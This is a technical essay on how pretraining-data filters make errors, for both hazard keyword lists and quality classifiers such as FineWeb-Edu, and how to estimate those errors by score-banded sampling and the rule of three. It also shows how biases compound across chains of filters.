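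Llama's labels suggest that a base rate of 1% is about right. Across the training, validation and test sets, Llama labelled 74,865 flagged web documents and classed 8,538 of them, or 11.4%, as targets. If those documents were typical of what the list flagged, 11.4% is a direct estimate of the list's precision on the web, which implies a base rate of 0.98%. Both estimates depend on Llama's labels, which may be wrong.

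There is much less evidence for the 98% recall. The test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the keywords, so the list was likely to flag them. The web pages in the test set can't be used to measure recall, since the list had flagged every one of them. A forum post or a lecture transcript might convey the same knowledge in plainer words, using fewer than two listed terms. If the list's recall on the web were 80%, and Llama's 11.4% were still correct, the corpus would contain 4.9 million target documents and the list would have wrongly kept nearly a million of them, twelve times as many as in the first calculation.

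O'Brien and colleagues say they did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real corpus because labelling so much text is difficult. Because the filtered models scored poorly on questions about the target material, they infer that recall was high enough. They acknowledge that the filters probably removed many documents wrongly, but considered this acceptable because they had chosen to filter too much rather than too little.

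### Moving the threshold

The ModernBERT stage returns some of the flagged documents to the corpus, and its threshold determines how many. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter removed 3.9 million pretraining documents (0.94%), compared with 34.5 million for the list alone. But if the corpus contained 4.1 million targets, the filter missed at least 250,000 of them, even if every removal was correct.

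The final phase of training used about 89 million documents, and the treatment of 2.6 million of them depended on whether the threshold was 0.5 or 0.0105.

A threshold of 0.0105 is less extreme than it looks, because a score of 0.5 does not mean that a web page has an even chance of being a target. A third of the documents in the classifier's training collection were targets, whereas Llama labeled about one in nine of the flagged web pages as targets. Even a score that was an accurate probability for the training collection would therefore be too high for those web pages.

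Developers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on a test set, which can be a bad choice for a hazard filter. F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, so it cannot reflect a developer's view that keeping one hazardous document is worse than losing ten harmless ones. *DETER* (2026) describes a filter meant to keep medical text out of an experimental model. The threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. The researchers instead removed the highest-scoring documents until they had removed 20% of the corpus's tokens. On the test set, this threshold caught 99% of the medical documents with a precision of 0.45.

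Experimenters often favour recall because their results are hard to interpret if the model has seen text the filter should have removed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how writing about AI affects the behaviour of models trained on it, used keyword rules that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The researchers replaced the flagged documents with others from the rest of the corpus, so the amount of training text did not shrink. They call the method "likely unsuitable for production training runs", where wrongful removals matter more.

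### Errors in quality labels

Quality filters also make errors on this scale, but it is harder to say what counts as one. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, describe a set of French and English language models and the classifier that helped choose their training text. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 web documents as low, medium or high quality, and trained a small multilingual encoder to predict the labels. The encoder's F1 score was 75.11%. On 10,000 test documents, its predictions compared with Llama's labels as follows:

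| Llama's label | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 922 | 463 | 77 | 1,462 |
| Medium | 203 | 5,219 | 623 | 6,045 |
| High | 32 | 531 | 1,930 | 2,493 |

The two models agreed on 81% of the documents, and 94% of their disagreements were between neighbouring labels. The classifier rarely confused the extremes, rating only 32 of the 2,493 high-quality documents as low.

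The result looks worse for a developer who keeps only the documents predicted to be high quality, as Godey and colleagues did with their English web text before narrowing the selection further. The filter would wrongly remove 563 (23%) of the 2,493 documents that Llama labelled high, and 700 (27%) of the 2,630 documents it kept would be errors. If the same proportions held across the English collection of 6.5 billion documents, the filter would wrongly remove about 370 million and wrongly keep about 450 million.

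These figures count every disagreement with Llama as an error by the classifier. Llama's instructions listed six criteria: accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general audience. A specialist article can be accurate and deep but of little use to a general audience, and the criteria don't determine whether its rating should be high or medium. The classifier was also at a disadvantage on long documents, because it processed only their first 512 tokens.

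The boundaries between the labels are also a choice. Godey and colleagues saved the probability Llama gave each possible label so that they could redraw the scale later. Moving the line between medium and high would turn some of the 1,154 confusions between those two labels into correct predictions, and some correct predictions into errors, without any change to the classifier. Experts can also disagree about borderline cases of hazardous biology, but they can usually check whether a document explains a particular technique. They have no comparable check for whether a gardening blog is of medium or high quality.

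Developers use benchmark comparisons to choose between quality filters. These comparisons can show that one selection of text is more useful than another for those benchmarks, but not which documents the filter misclassified.

### Estimating errors from samples

If a developer can define the target class, they can estimate error rates from random samples without reading the whole corpus. They need separate samples of removed and kept documents to estimate what share of each was misclassified.

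A fairly small sample of removed documents is enough to estimate precision. If a reader checks 1,000 documents drawn at random from the 34.5 million that the keyword list flagged and finds 116 targets, the estimated precision is 11.6%. The margin of error is about two percentage points at 95% confidence, and it would be nearly the same if the list had flagged ten times as many documents.

*No Language Left Behind* (2022), a translation project covering 200 languages, included a check of this kind on web text. Annotators judged whether an early classifier had correctly labelled several thousand randomly chosen sentences that it had assigned to 74 less common languages. Such a sample can reveal text assigned to the wrong language, but not how much text in those 74 languages the classifier had failed to recognise.

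To measure recall, someone has to read documents that the filter kept, and errors among them can be very rare. With a base rate of 1% and a recall of 98%, the keyword list wrongly kept 82,000 of 375 million documents, or about one in 4,600. A reader who checked 1,000 kept documents would have an 80% chance of finding none of these errors.

Finding none still gives some information. If a share *p* of the kept documents are targets, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample:

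(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the **rule of three**: if a random sample of *n* documents contains no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

On a large corpus, even a low bound on the share of kept documents that are targets can allow many targets. If a sample of 3,000 kept documents contains no targets, fewer than about one kept document in 1,000 is a target. Among 375 million kept documents, that bound allows up to 375,000 targets, more than four times the 82,000 in the example.

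To bring the bound down to 82,000, the reader would need a sample of about 13,700 documents with none wrongly kept. If the corpus contained 82,000 wrongly kept documents, a sample of that size would include three of them on average, and would include none only one time in twenty. Estimating their number to within 20% would take about 96 examples of wrongly kept documents, and the reader would have to check roughly 440,000 documents to find that many. At two minutes each, this is more than seven years of full-time work.

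### Sampling by score band

Readers would spend most of that time on irrelevant documents, such as recipes and football reports. A faster method is to divide the corpus into bands by classifier score and read more documents from the bands where errors are likely. Each band's result is then weighted by the band's size. If band *b* has *N_b* documents, and a reader finds *k_b* targets among the *n_b* documents checked, the estimated number of targets in the corpus is the sum of *N_b* × *k_b* / *n_b* over all bands.

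*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of some of the score bands of SafeLM, a safety classifier that scores documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). The researchers ran SafeLM on a corpus of about 500 million documents and treated scores of 3 or more as harmful. They used the scores mainly to decide which documents should carry a written comment on the values at stake, but they also trained a comparison model that learned nothing from the harmful documents.

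For the audit, Claude Opus 4.6 rescored some of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that SafeLM had given the top score of 5, Claude agreed that 2.7% were severe and rated 61% as benign. The benign ones included domain registration records, spam, source code and safety data sheets. Of 1,000 documents that SafeLM had scored 3 or 4, Claude rated 0.3% as severe.

About 1.0% of the documents had a score of 5, and 3.7% had a 3 or a 4. On 500 million documents, this gives roughly:

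- 5 million documents with a score of 5, of which 2.7%, or 135,000, are severe;
- 18.5 million documents with a score of 3 or 4, of which 0.3%, or about 55,000, are severe.

Severe documents are nine times rarer in the lower bands, but those bands are so large that they still contain nearly 30% of all severe documents. The 30% figure is very rough because it is based on only three documents.

Minder and colleagues did not sample documents that scored below 3, so, as they point out, the audit cannot measure what the classifier missed. Those documents make up 95% of the corpus. If one in 1,000 of them were severe, there would be about 476,000 severe documents among them, more than twice as many as in all the flagged bands combined.

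SafeLM's low precision results partly from its training, which *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes. The developers added 9,000 toxic texts, from the forum 4chan and two research collections, to 30,000 ordinary web pages, so toxic text was much more common in training than on the web. They also gave much more weight to errors on unsafe examples, 100 times as much for the larger classifiers, to catch as much unsafe text as possible.

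### A worked sampling plan

Suppose that a developer wants to estimate the recall of the keyword list on the 410 million documents. The number of listed terms in a document can serve as its score. The list removes documents with two or more terms, and the kept documents divide into those with one term and those with none. The sizes of the two kept bands and the readers' findings below are invented:

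| Band | Documents | Number read | Targets found | Estimated targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed (two or more terms) | 34.5 million | 1,000 | 116 | 4.0 million |
| Kept, one term | 35.4 million | 10,000 | 15 | 53,000 |
| Kept, no terms | 340 million | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 4.0 million out of 4.053 million, or 98.7%. If the developer pooled the two kept samples without weighting them, the error rate would be 15 in 15,000, or 0.1%. Applying that rate to all 375.4 million kept documents would give 375,000 wrongly kept documents, seven times too many. The pooled rate is too high because two-thirds of the sample came from the band with one term, which contains less than a tenth of the kept documents.

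The zero in the last row is the weak point of the plan. By the rule of three, finding no targets in a sample of 5,000 is consistent with a rate of up to 0.06%, or 204,000 of the band's 340 million documents. With that many targets in the last band, recall would be about 94%. The estimate for the middle band is also uncertain because it is based on only 15 targets found, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 30,000 to 88,000.

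The whole plan requires 16,000 readings, or about 530 hours at two minutes each. Most of any extra time should go to the band with no listed terms. If a sample of 25,500 documents from that band contained no target documents, the bound would fall from 204,000 to 40,000, or about 1% of all target documents. Bands help only if the score is related to the errors, and reading more documents that contain listed terms won't find the target documents that contain none.

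### When the labels are wrong

So far, the calculations have assumed that readers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that a reader recognises a share *s* of the target documents and wrongly labels a share *e* of the others as targets. If the true rate in a band is *p*, the rate that the reader reports will be:

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*

Solving for *p* gives a corrected estimate, *p* = (*q* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

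For the removed documents, moderate errors make little difference. With *s* = 90% and *e* = 2%, the reported 11.6% becomes 10.9%. In the kept bands, a much smaller error rate can ruin the estimate because targets are so rare, which is the same base-rate problem the filter faces. If the reader mislabels just one harmless document in 1,000, the corrected estimate for the band with one term falls from 53,000 to about 20,000. In the band with no terms, a sample of 5,000 would produce about five false alarms even if the band contained no targets, and scaling these up to 340 million documents would give an estimate of 340,000 targets.

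A developer can catch false alarms by having a second, more expert reader check every document the first reader labels as a target, which in the kept bands means only a handful of extra checks. Missed targets are harder to handle because the second reader never sees them. If the first reader recognises only 80% of targets, a clean sample of *n* documents limits the true rate to about 3.75/*n* instead of 3/*n*. Such misses are a realistic risk because, as Shilov and colleagues note, unwanted content often sits inside otherwise harmless documents.

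Using a language model as the reader makes large samples practical, but the model may make far more mistakes than these examples assume. *Safety Pretraining* reports that when SafeLM's developers tried several small models as labellers, the Llama models often gave a 4 or a 5 to text that human reviewers had scored 0. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses for suggesting self-harm and possible exposure to radiation. The article opens with a joke about the Earth ending in a ball of fire. A small Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, for "illegal activity".

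The formula for *q* also assumes that the reader's errors are independent of the filter's, which is probably false if the same model helped to build the filter. Llama 3.3 70B chose the terms on O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list and labelled the web pages used to train their second-stage classifier. If Llama failed to recognise some form of the target knowledge, the filter would probably keep documents containing it, and Llama, used as the reader, would label them harmless. The measured recall would then be high however many documents the audit sampled.

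## Why the errors are systematic

A filter's mistakes depend on what a document is like. The filter rejects the same kinds of text each time, so they make up a smaller share of the corpus however much the developer collects. If the mistakes were random, the surviving text would be a smaller sample of the same mixture, and the developer could make up the loss by crawling more of the web.

### How uneven retention changes a corpus

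A simple formula gives a group's share of the corpus after filtering:

new share = old share × group's retention rate / overall retention rate

Suppose that practical advice on forums makes up 1% of a crawl of 1 billion documents, and that a filter keeps 2% of it and 10% of everything else. The filtered corpus then contains 200,000 forum documents and 99 million others, so the forums' share falls from 1% to about 0.2%. If the filter had kept a random tenth of all documents, their share would still be 1%.

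A crawl ten times as large would leave 2 million forum documents among 992 million, which is still 0.2%. A developer with a fixed number of training tokens would therefore train the model on no more of this text than before.

The difference between random and systematic errors matters most for knowledge that appears on few pages. If 50 pages explain how to repair an old pump, and a filter keeps a random tenth of the web, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. But if all 50 are rambling forum posts and the filter rejects such posts, none survives, and adding more posts like them would not help.

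A quality filter makes a systematic error when it keeps one kind of document more often than another that deserves the same treatment by the developer's own standard. Unequal retention alone does not show such an error, since the filter is supposed to keep less spam than textbook prose. These errors are hard to establish from ordinary web pages, because pages that differ in style usually differ in content too. An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing a page's style while keeping its content the same.

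### Rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, an open language model, rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told it to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia, all built on the same encoder.

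| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly reached 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that originally scored 2 or lower but passed the usual threshold of 3 once rewritten. For FineWeb-Edu, the paper reports 6% in its body and about 7% in its abstract. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps about 8% of FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose the least of the three, but at a stricter threshold of 4 it let through the largest share of rewritten pages, about 1%.

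In one published example, a customer's account of a cup of tea with rose and chocolate chips scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which has a formal heading and refers to the customer as "a user", scored 2.76, which rounds up to 3. Rewriting a blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku raised its score from −0.04 to 1.79. A description of a classroom exercise on binary code originally scored 4.17, and rewriting it hardly changed the score.

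Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used another classifier to sort FineWeb into 26 domains, took 20,000 pages from each, and scored original and rewritten versions with FineWeb-Edu. The rewritten pages scored higher on average in every domain. In books and literature, their lower quartile was nearly as high as the originals' median. The original pages' scores also differed greatly between domains, with science among the highest, so a single threshold keeps a much larger share of some subjects than of others.

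These numbers are approximate, as the researchers acknowledge, because automatic rewriting makes mistakes. Even among the published examples, the rewritten binary exercise ends with a new sentence recommending it to educators, although the instructions forbade additions. Rewriting also tidies grammar and adds headings, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes.

Part of the increase also follows from Hugging Face's grading prompt for FineWeb-Edu, which mentions disorganised writing in its description of two-point pages and "a clear and consistent writing style" at four points. A better-organised version of the same lesson can therefore deserve a higher grade. But the third point is for pages that introduce key concepts from the school curriculum, and neither version of the tea review does so. For pages like this one, the classifier treats style as evidence of educational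 content that is not there.

The same bias probably leads to wrongful removals. A useful explanation written in a chatty, untidy way scores lower than it would in encyclopedic prose, and some such pages will fall below the threshold for that reason alone. The experiment doesn't show how many, because nobody checked which of the original pages were worth keeping.

### What the reference set teaches

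Classifiers trained on a reference set can pick up such cues more directly. They score a document by how much more common its features are in the reference set than on the web, so any feature that separates the two collections can count as quality. For example, Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained with OpenOrca as the reference set preferred short documents. A classifier trained on KnowledgePile had no such preference, so the fault came from the choice of reference set, not the method itself.

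The researchers also used benchmark questions as the reference set. If the classifiers had learned what the questions were about, the highest-scoring web pages should have been the most similar to the benchmark. Often they weren't, even according to the text encoder on which the classifiers were built. This suggests that these classifiers too had learned incidental features. The choice of reference set also affected which pages were rejected, as the bottom tenth of the ranking varied considerably between sets while the middle stayed similar.

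Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, who developed the multilingual corpus FineWeb2-HQ, compared reference sets in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*. In tests on five languages, they trained classifiers on several sets, filtered web data with each classifier, and trained models with 1 billion parameters on the results. Combining all the sets worked best. Two of the sets, used alone, produced worse models than no filtering. One was Include-Base-44, a collection of exam questions whose German part consists mainly of questions from driving tests. The other, a set of conversations with AI assistants, supplied fewer than 2,000 examples per language, which may have been too few.

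The text that a classifier learns to reject also matters. If the negative examples are a random sample of the web, many of them are menus, advertisements and broken pages, and a classifier can separate these from the reference set by fluency alone. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) used negatives that are harder to distinguish. They scored the web with one classifier, took documents between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which tend to be well written but uninformative, and trained a second classifier to reject them. For French, this raised the resulting language model's average accuracy from 40.9% to 41.7%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because changing the random sample used to train a classifier could shift French accuracy by about as much.

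### Judging a document by its opening

Many gatekeeper classifiers never process most of a long document. Messmer and colleagues used only the first 512 tokens, "assuming they are representative of the entire document", and the FineWeb-Edu classifier has the same limit. That assumption is safer for an encyclopedia article, which usually starts by stating its subject, than for a forum thread, which may start with a confused question and contain the useful answer much further down. If so, the classifier will tend to underrate the thread, and the error will recur on every thread built that way.

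How much a classifier misses by reading only the start of a text depends on what it is meant to detect. In *Beyond Token Limits* (2025), models that read 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens sorted texts by policy topic about equally well. A text's opening often reveals its topic, and about 83% of the texts were shorter than 2,048 tokens.

*Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) reports that small classifiers performed about 7 percentage points better on average at judging educational value when they could read 8,192 tokens instead of 512. For less common languages such as Irish and Maltese, the improvement was as much as 12 points. One possible reason is that tokenizers, which split text into tokens, often break words in these languages into more pieces, so 512 tokens cover less of the document.

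The two results are compatible. A document's subject is usually clear from the first few paragraphs, but a classifier has to read further to tell whether the document explains it well. The same problem could affect a hazard filter if a dangerous procedure comes late in a document that opens harmlessly.

### Faults in the teacher's labels

When a small classifier learns from a larger model's grades, its disagreement with human readers has two parts:

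classifier's score − human score = (classifier's score − teacher's score) + (teacher's score − human score)

FineWeb-Edu's F1 score is measured against Llama's grades, so it shows only how closely the classifier matches Llama. It can't reveal errors in the grades themselves, however large the test set is. If those errors are random, they tend to cancel out over hundreds of thousands of labelled pages, but if Llama consistently overrates a certain kind of page, additional labels teach the classifier to overrate it too.

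Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz looked for errors of this second sort. They had master's students on a language-processing course grade 100 documents, with three students grading each one, using the same instructions that FineWeb-Edu's teacher had received. On average, the students' scores were 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer version of the original teacher. The researchers conclude that many of the classifiers' problems come from the teacher.

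But the figure of 0.77 comes from a sample that doesn't represent ordinary web pages. The researchers took the documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, then selected equal numbers with each of Llama's grades. High grades are rare on the web, so the sample contained far more highly graded pages than a random one would. If some of the high grades were mistakes, this selection would widen the gap.

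A teacher that overrated every document equally would also do little harm, because the documents would stay in the same order and the developer could compensate by raising the threshold. *Judging Quality Across Languages* supports this by comparing two teacher models on Spanish text. Mistral's grades matched human grades more often than Gemma's did, but both models ranked documents about equally well, and the researchers concluded that ranking well matters much more than matching human grades when selecting training data. A teacher does harm when it overrates some kinds of text more than others. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz do not report how Llama graded the original and rewritten versions of the same page, so their human scores show that Llama overrated this sample, but not that it shared the classifiers' bias toward encyclopedic style.

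In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) found in early tests that a vague question about a document's overall quality could produce inconsistent grades from GPT-4o, so they asked about narrower properties instead, such as educational value or toxicity. Narrow questions make the grades more consistent but also build the developer's preferences into the filter. For example, even a perfectly consistent teacher model following FineWeb-Edu's prompt would give advanced material lower grades.

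### Classifiers applied to other languages

A classifier can make far more errors on text unlike its training data. Almeida and colleagues tested the FineWeb-Edu classifier, trained only on English, on 10,000 Portuguese web pages. They compared it with their own classifier, trained on 110,000 Portuguese pages that GPT-4o had graded using a translation of the FineWeb-Edu prompt. With a threshold of 3, their classifier had an F1 score of 0.77 and the English one 0.48. For predicting the exact grade, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13.

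GPT-4o gave a grade of 3 or more to only about 10% of the Portuguese pages it labelled, so a program that rejected every page would be right about 90% of them. If precision, recall and F1 are averaged equally over the good and poor pages, that program would score 0.45, 0.50 and 0.47. The English classifier scored 0.45, 0.50 and 0.48. If Almeida and colleagues averaged their results this way, the classifier was rejecting nearly all the Portuguese pages, both good and poor.

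The comparison somewhat favours the Portuguese classifier, because it learned from the same teacher that supplied the test labels, while the English classifier learned from Llama. But a different teacher would not normally make a filter reject almost everything.

Turki and colleagues got a very different result with classifiers built on XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder pretrained on text in about 100 languages. They applied several classifiers to French web pages, compared the rankings with those of a classifier trained on French examples, and trained 1-billion-parameter models on each selection.

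| Classifier used on French pages | Rank correlation with the French classifier | Language model's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.5% |
| French | – | 40.9% |
| Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic | 0.88 | 41.5% |
| Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan | 0.71 | 40.6% |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two classifiers put the pages in the same order. The Nordic classifier, which had no French examples, came close to 1, and the model trained on its selection did at least as well as the one trained on the French classifier's selection. The 0.6-point difference between those two models is smaller than the 0.8-point variation from changing the random sample of training examples.

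More surprisingly, the languages most closely related to French transferred less well. Turki and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned grammatical patterns of Spanish and Italian that do not quite fit French. It is at least as plausible that the lower correlation reflects a change in the reference texts. The French and Nordic classifiers used one collection, while the classifier for the other Romance languages used a version enlarged with additional chats and encyclopedia text.

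The researchers also warn that the successful transfer between languages may depend on formatting. Reference texts in every language included similar instruction templates, so a classifier that learned to recognise these in Swedish could find similar formatting in French. It would transfer well but keep the bias towards presentation that the Wikipedia experiment exposed. Two classifiers whose scores correlate highly may therefore be making the same mistakes.

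Even when a classifier's ranking carries over to a new language, its scores may not. The Nordic classifier scored 90% of French pages below about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the top tenth would give a useful selection, but keeping only pages that scored above 0.5 would discard most of the French text. The same problem may explain part of the Portuguese failure, since Almeida and colleagues kept the English threshold of 3 and did not report how well the English classifier ranked the pages.

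When documents are chosen by rank, the share to keep must still be set for each language. Using a classifier trained on many languages together, Turki and colleagues raised the retention rate for French from 10% to 15%, and the accuracy of the model trained on the filtered text rose from 40.6% to 42.1%. Spanish improved by only 0.4 points. Arabic has much less text, and keeping 56% of it worked best. Keeping only 10% and repeating it ten times lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 37.0%.

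### The case for preferring expository text

A developer could reply that most of this is intended. A quality filter is supposed to change what is in the corpus, and clear explanatory prose may be better for training. Benchmark results lend this considerable support. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while training on the next-best public dataset took about 300 billion to reach a similar score.

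Much of the benefit comes from the change in composition, and less from the choice of individual documents. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a web corpus into 24 topics, such as health or games, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. The researchers then built a corpus that roughly matched the mix of topics and formats in the text the FineWeb-Edu filter selected, but chose the documents within each topic-format combination at random. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on this corpus achieved 73% of the filter's gain on MMLU and 84% of its average gain across nine benchmarks.

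For the DataComp-LM filter, the same procedure recovered only 35% of the average gain, so this filter depends more on which documents it picks within each kind. It also kept far more text about entertainment and games, and more comment sections and creative writing, than FineWeb-Edu did. Two filters that both improve benchmark scores can therefore systematically favor different kinds of text, which makes it hard to argue that either filter's preferences define good text.

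The benefits are also uneven. In the experiments by Wettig and colleagues, the FineWeb-Edu filter raised MMLU accuracy from 30.3% to 34.3% but lowered accuracy on three tests of everyday reasoning. HellaSwag fell from 57.5% to 56.0%, PIQA from 71.3% to 69.9%, and Social IQa, which asks about social situations, from 49.9% to 47.9%. Perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 12.1 without the filter to 14.7 with it. The model trained on the corpus that copied only the filter's proportions of topics and formats had a perplexity of 12.9. Most of the increase came from the filter's choice of documents within each topic and format, which is where one would expect a narrow preference in style to have its effect.

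Benchmarks may overstate the value of these filters for another reason. Godey and colleagues found that commonly used quality classifiers give very high scores to benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web. A strict filter can therefore increase the share of leaked test material in the corpus and raise benchmark scores without making the model more capable. Their own filter, which aimed at good writing in general, produced models with weaker benchmark results, but a language model used as a judge tended to prefer those models' text to that of comparable models. The judge may have stylistic preferences, and the models differed in more than their filters, so this comparison shows only that benchmark scores and writing quality can diverge.

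The Wikipedia experiment is harder to answer with benchmark results, because the rewriting was supposed to preserve the content. The best available reply is that the rewritten pages were better training text. Other developers do rewrite web pages in this style to improve them for training, though they have done this with text that had already passed a filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train a model on the pages that passed only after rewriting, so their results cannot rule this out. But even if the reply is correct, it supports rewriting untidy pages more than discarding them, since the originals already contained the information.

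Developers can keep much of a quality filter's benefit while choosing the mix of text themselves. Wettig and colleagues decided in advance how much text to take from each topic and format, then used the filter only to choose documents within each, so every kind of text had, in effect, its own threshold. With FineWeb-Edu as the filter, this raised average accuracy from 54.2% to 56.2% and HellaSwag accuracy from 56.0% to 62.5%, although they had chosen the proportions partly to do well on HellaSwag. The method can protect only the categories that a developer defines. Within a category such as health tutorials, the filter can still favour the pages that sound most like an encyclopedia.

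## How errors build up across a chain of filters

A web page usually has to pass several filters before a model trains on it, and one rejection is enough to exclude it. A chain of filters can therefore remove most of a certain kind of text even if each filter removes little of it on its own. The total loss depends on how often each filter errs and how much the filters' rejections overlap.

### Multiplying retention rates

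Let *r*₁ be the share of some kind of text that survives the first filter, *r*₂ the share of those survivors that passes the second, and so on. After *n* filters, the share that remains is:

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

If each of five filters keeps 95% of useful encyclopedia-style articles, 77% of them reach the corpus (0.95⁵). If each keeps 80% of useful forum threads, only 33% do (0.8⁵). A difference of 15 percentage points at each stage therefore makes the articles 2.4 times as likely as the threads to reach the corpus. A crawl with equal amounts of the two would produce a corpus with 70% articles and 30% threads.

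Multiplying the rates is always correct if the developer measures each one on the documents that reached that filter. Developers often test a filter on unfiltered text instead. Multiplying those rates is correct only if the filters err independently, so that a document that has passed one filter is no more likely than any other to pass the next.

Mixing kinds of text is enough to break this condition. In the example, each filter keeps 87.5% of the unfiltered mixture, and five such rates multiply to 51%. The five filters together actually keep 55%, because threads become scarcer at each stage, which raises the average retention rate to 90% by the fifth filter.

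### When filters reject the same documents

Suppose that two filters keep shares *a* and *b* of the same useful documents, and that ρ is the correlation between their decisions (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical). The share that passes both is:

*ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

If two filters each keep 80% of the useful documents and their decisions have correlation ρ, together they keep 64% + 16% × ρ. That is 64% if the filters are independent, 72% if the correlation is 0.5, and 80% if they reject exactly the same useful documents. If they never reject the same useful document, they keep 60%.

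With five filters the range is much wider. Suppose that useful text comes in five equally common kinds and that each filter, run on the whole crawl, would reject a fifth of it:

- If all five filters reject the same kind, 80% of the text survives, but that kind is gone.
- If each rejects a random fifth, 33% survives, including about a third of every kind.
- If each rejects a different kind, nothing survives.

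A chain of filters can therefore have the smallest total loss and still remove every page of one kind, while a much larger random loss leaves some pages of every kind. As with a single filter, crawling more pages makes up only for the random loss.

### Requiring two filters to agree

A developer with two hazard filters can remove a document when both flag it or when either does. Let *R*_A and *R*_B be the filters' recall, and *F*_A and *F*_B their wrongful-removal rates. If the filters err independently, both on hazardous documents and on harmless ones, then:

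| Rule | Recall | Wrongful-removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove if both flag | *R*_A × *R*_B | *F*_A × *F*_B |
| Remove if either flags | 1 − (1 − *R*_A)(1 − *R*_B) | 1 − (1 − *F*_A)(1 − *F*_B) |

For example, take a corpus of 1 million documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous, and two filters that each have 90% recall and wrongly remove 5% of harmless documents. The last two rows show what happens if the filters' decisions have a correlation of 0.5 within each group:

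| Rule | Hazardous removed | Harmless removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 9,000 | 49,500 | 90% | 15% |
| Both flag, independent | 8,100 | 2,500 | 81% | 77% |
| Either flags, independent | 9,900 | 96,500 | 99% | 9% |
| Both flag, correlated | 8,550 | 26,000 | 85.5% | 25% |
| Either flags, correlated | 9,450 | 73,000 | 94.5% | 11% |

Removing a document only when both filters flag it raises precision and lowers recall, and removing it when either one flags it does the opposite. Both effects are weaker when the filters' errors are correlated. A second, independent filter would clear 95% of the harmless documents that the first one flagged, but a correlated one clears less than half. The two-stage filter that O'Brien and colleagues built requires both flags, since the keyword list flags documents first and ModernBERT can only return some of them to the corpus.

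An ordinary chain of quality filters follows the second rule, because any stage can remove a document. Each added stage catches more junk but also wrongly removes more good documents.

Automated judges seldom err independently. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied language models that judge the output of other systems, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors all have the same pairwise correlation ρ are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. For these ten judges, that gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, the same figure that Hossain and colleagues report.

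A cascade, in which a cheap judge is followed by an expensive one, has a similar weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that large language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper judge, and that cascades of the two gained little. Grading answers against a rubric is a different task from filtering web pages, so the results don't carry over directly, but they are a reason to measure how often two filters make the same errors before relying on formulas that assume their errors are independent.

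### From FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu

*The FineWeb Datasets* gives token counts for most of the stages between 96 Common Crawl releases and the educational corpus.

| Stage | Tokens left | Share of previous stage | Share of first published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Not published | – | – |
| Adult-site blocklist, English classifier, first set of rules | 36 trillion | Not published | 100% |
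| Deduplication within each crawl | 20 trillion | 56% | 56% |
| Two further sets of rules | 15 trillion | 75% | 42% |
| Educational classifier | 1.3 trillion | about 8% | 3.6% |

FineWeb's published counts leave out the losses from its early filters, and early filters can remove the most documents. In Li and colleagues' pipeline, the English requirement alone removed about half of the documents, and the other rules removed about 60% of the rest.

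There is also no token count for the whole corpus after the first of the two further sets of rules. On a single crawl from 2019, that set, borrowed from an older corpus called C4, removed about 7% of tokens, and the second, which Hugging Face designed, removed about 22%. Multiplying the two retention rates gives 0.93 × 0.78, or about 73%, close to the 75% that the rounded totals imply.

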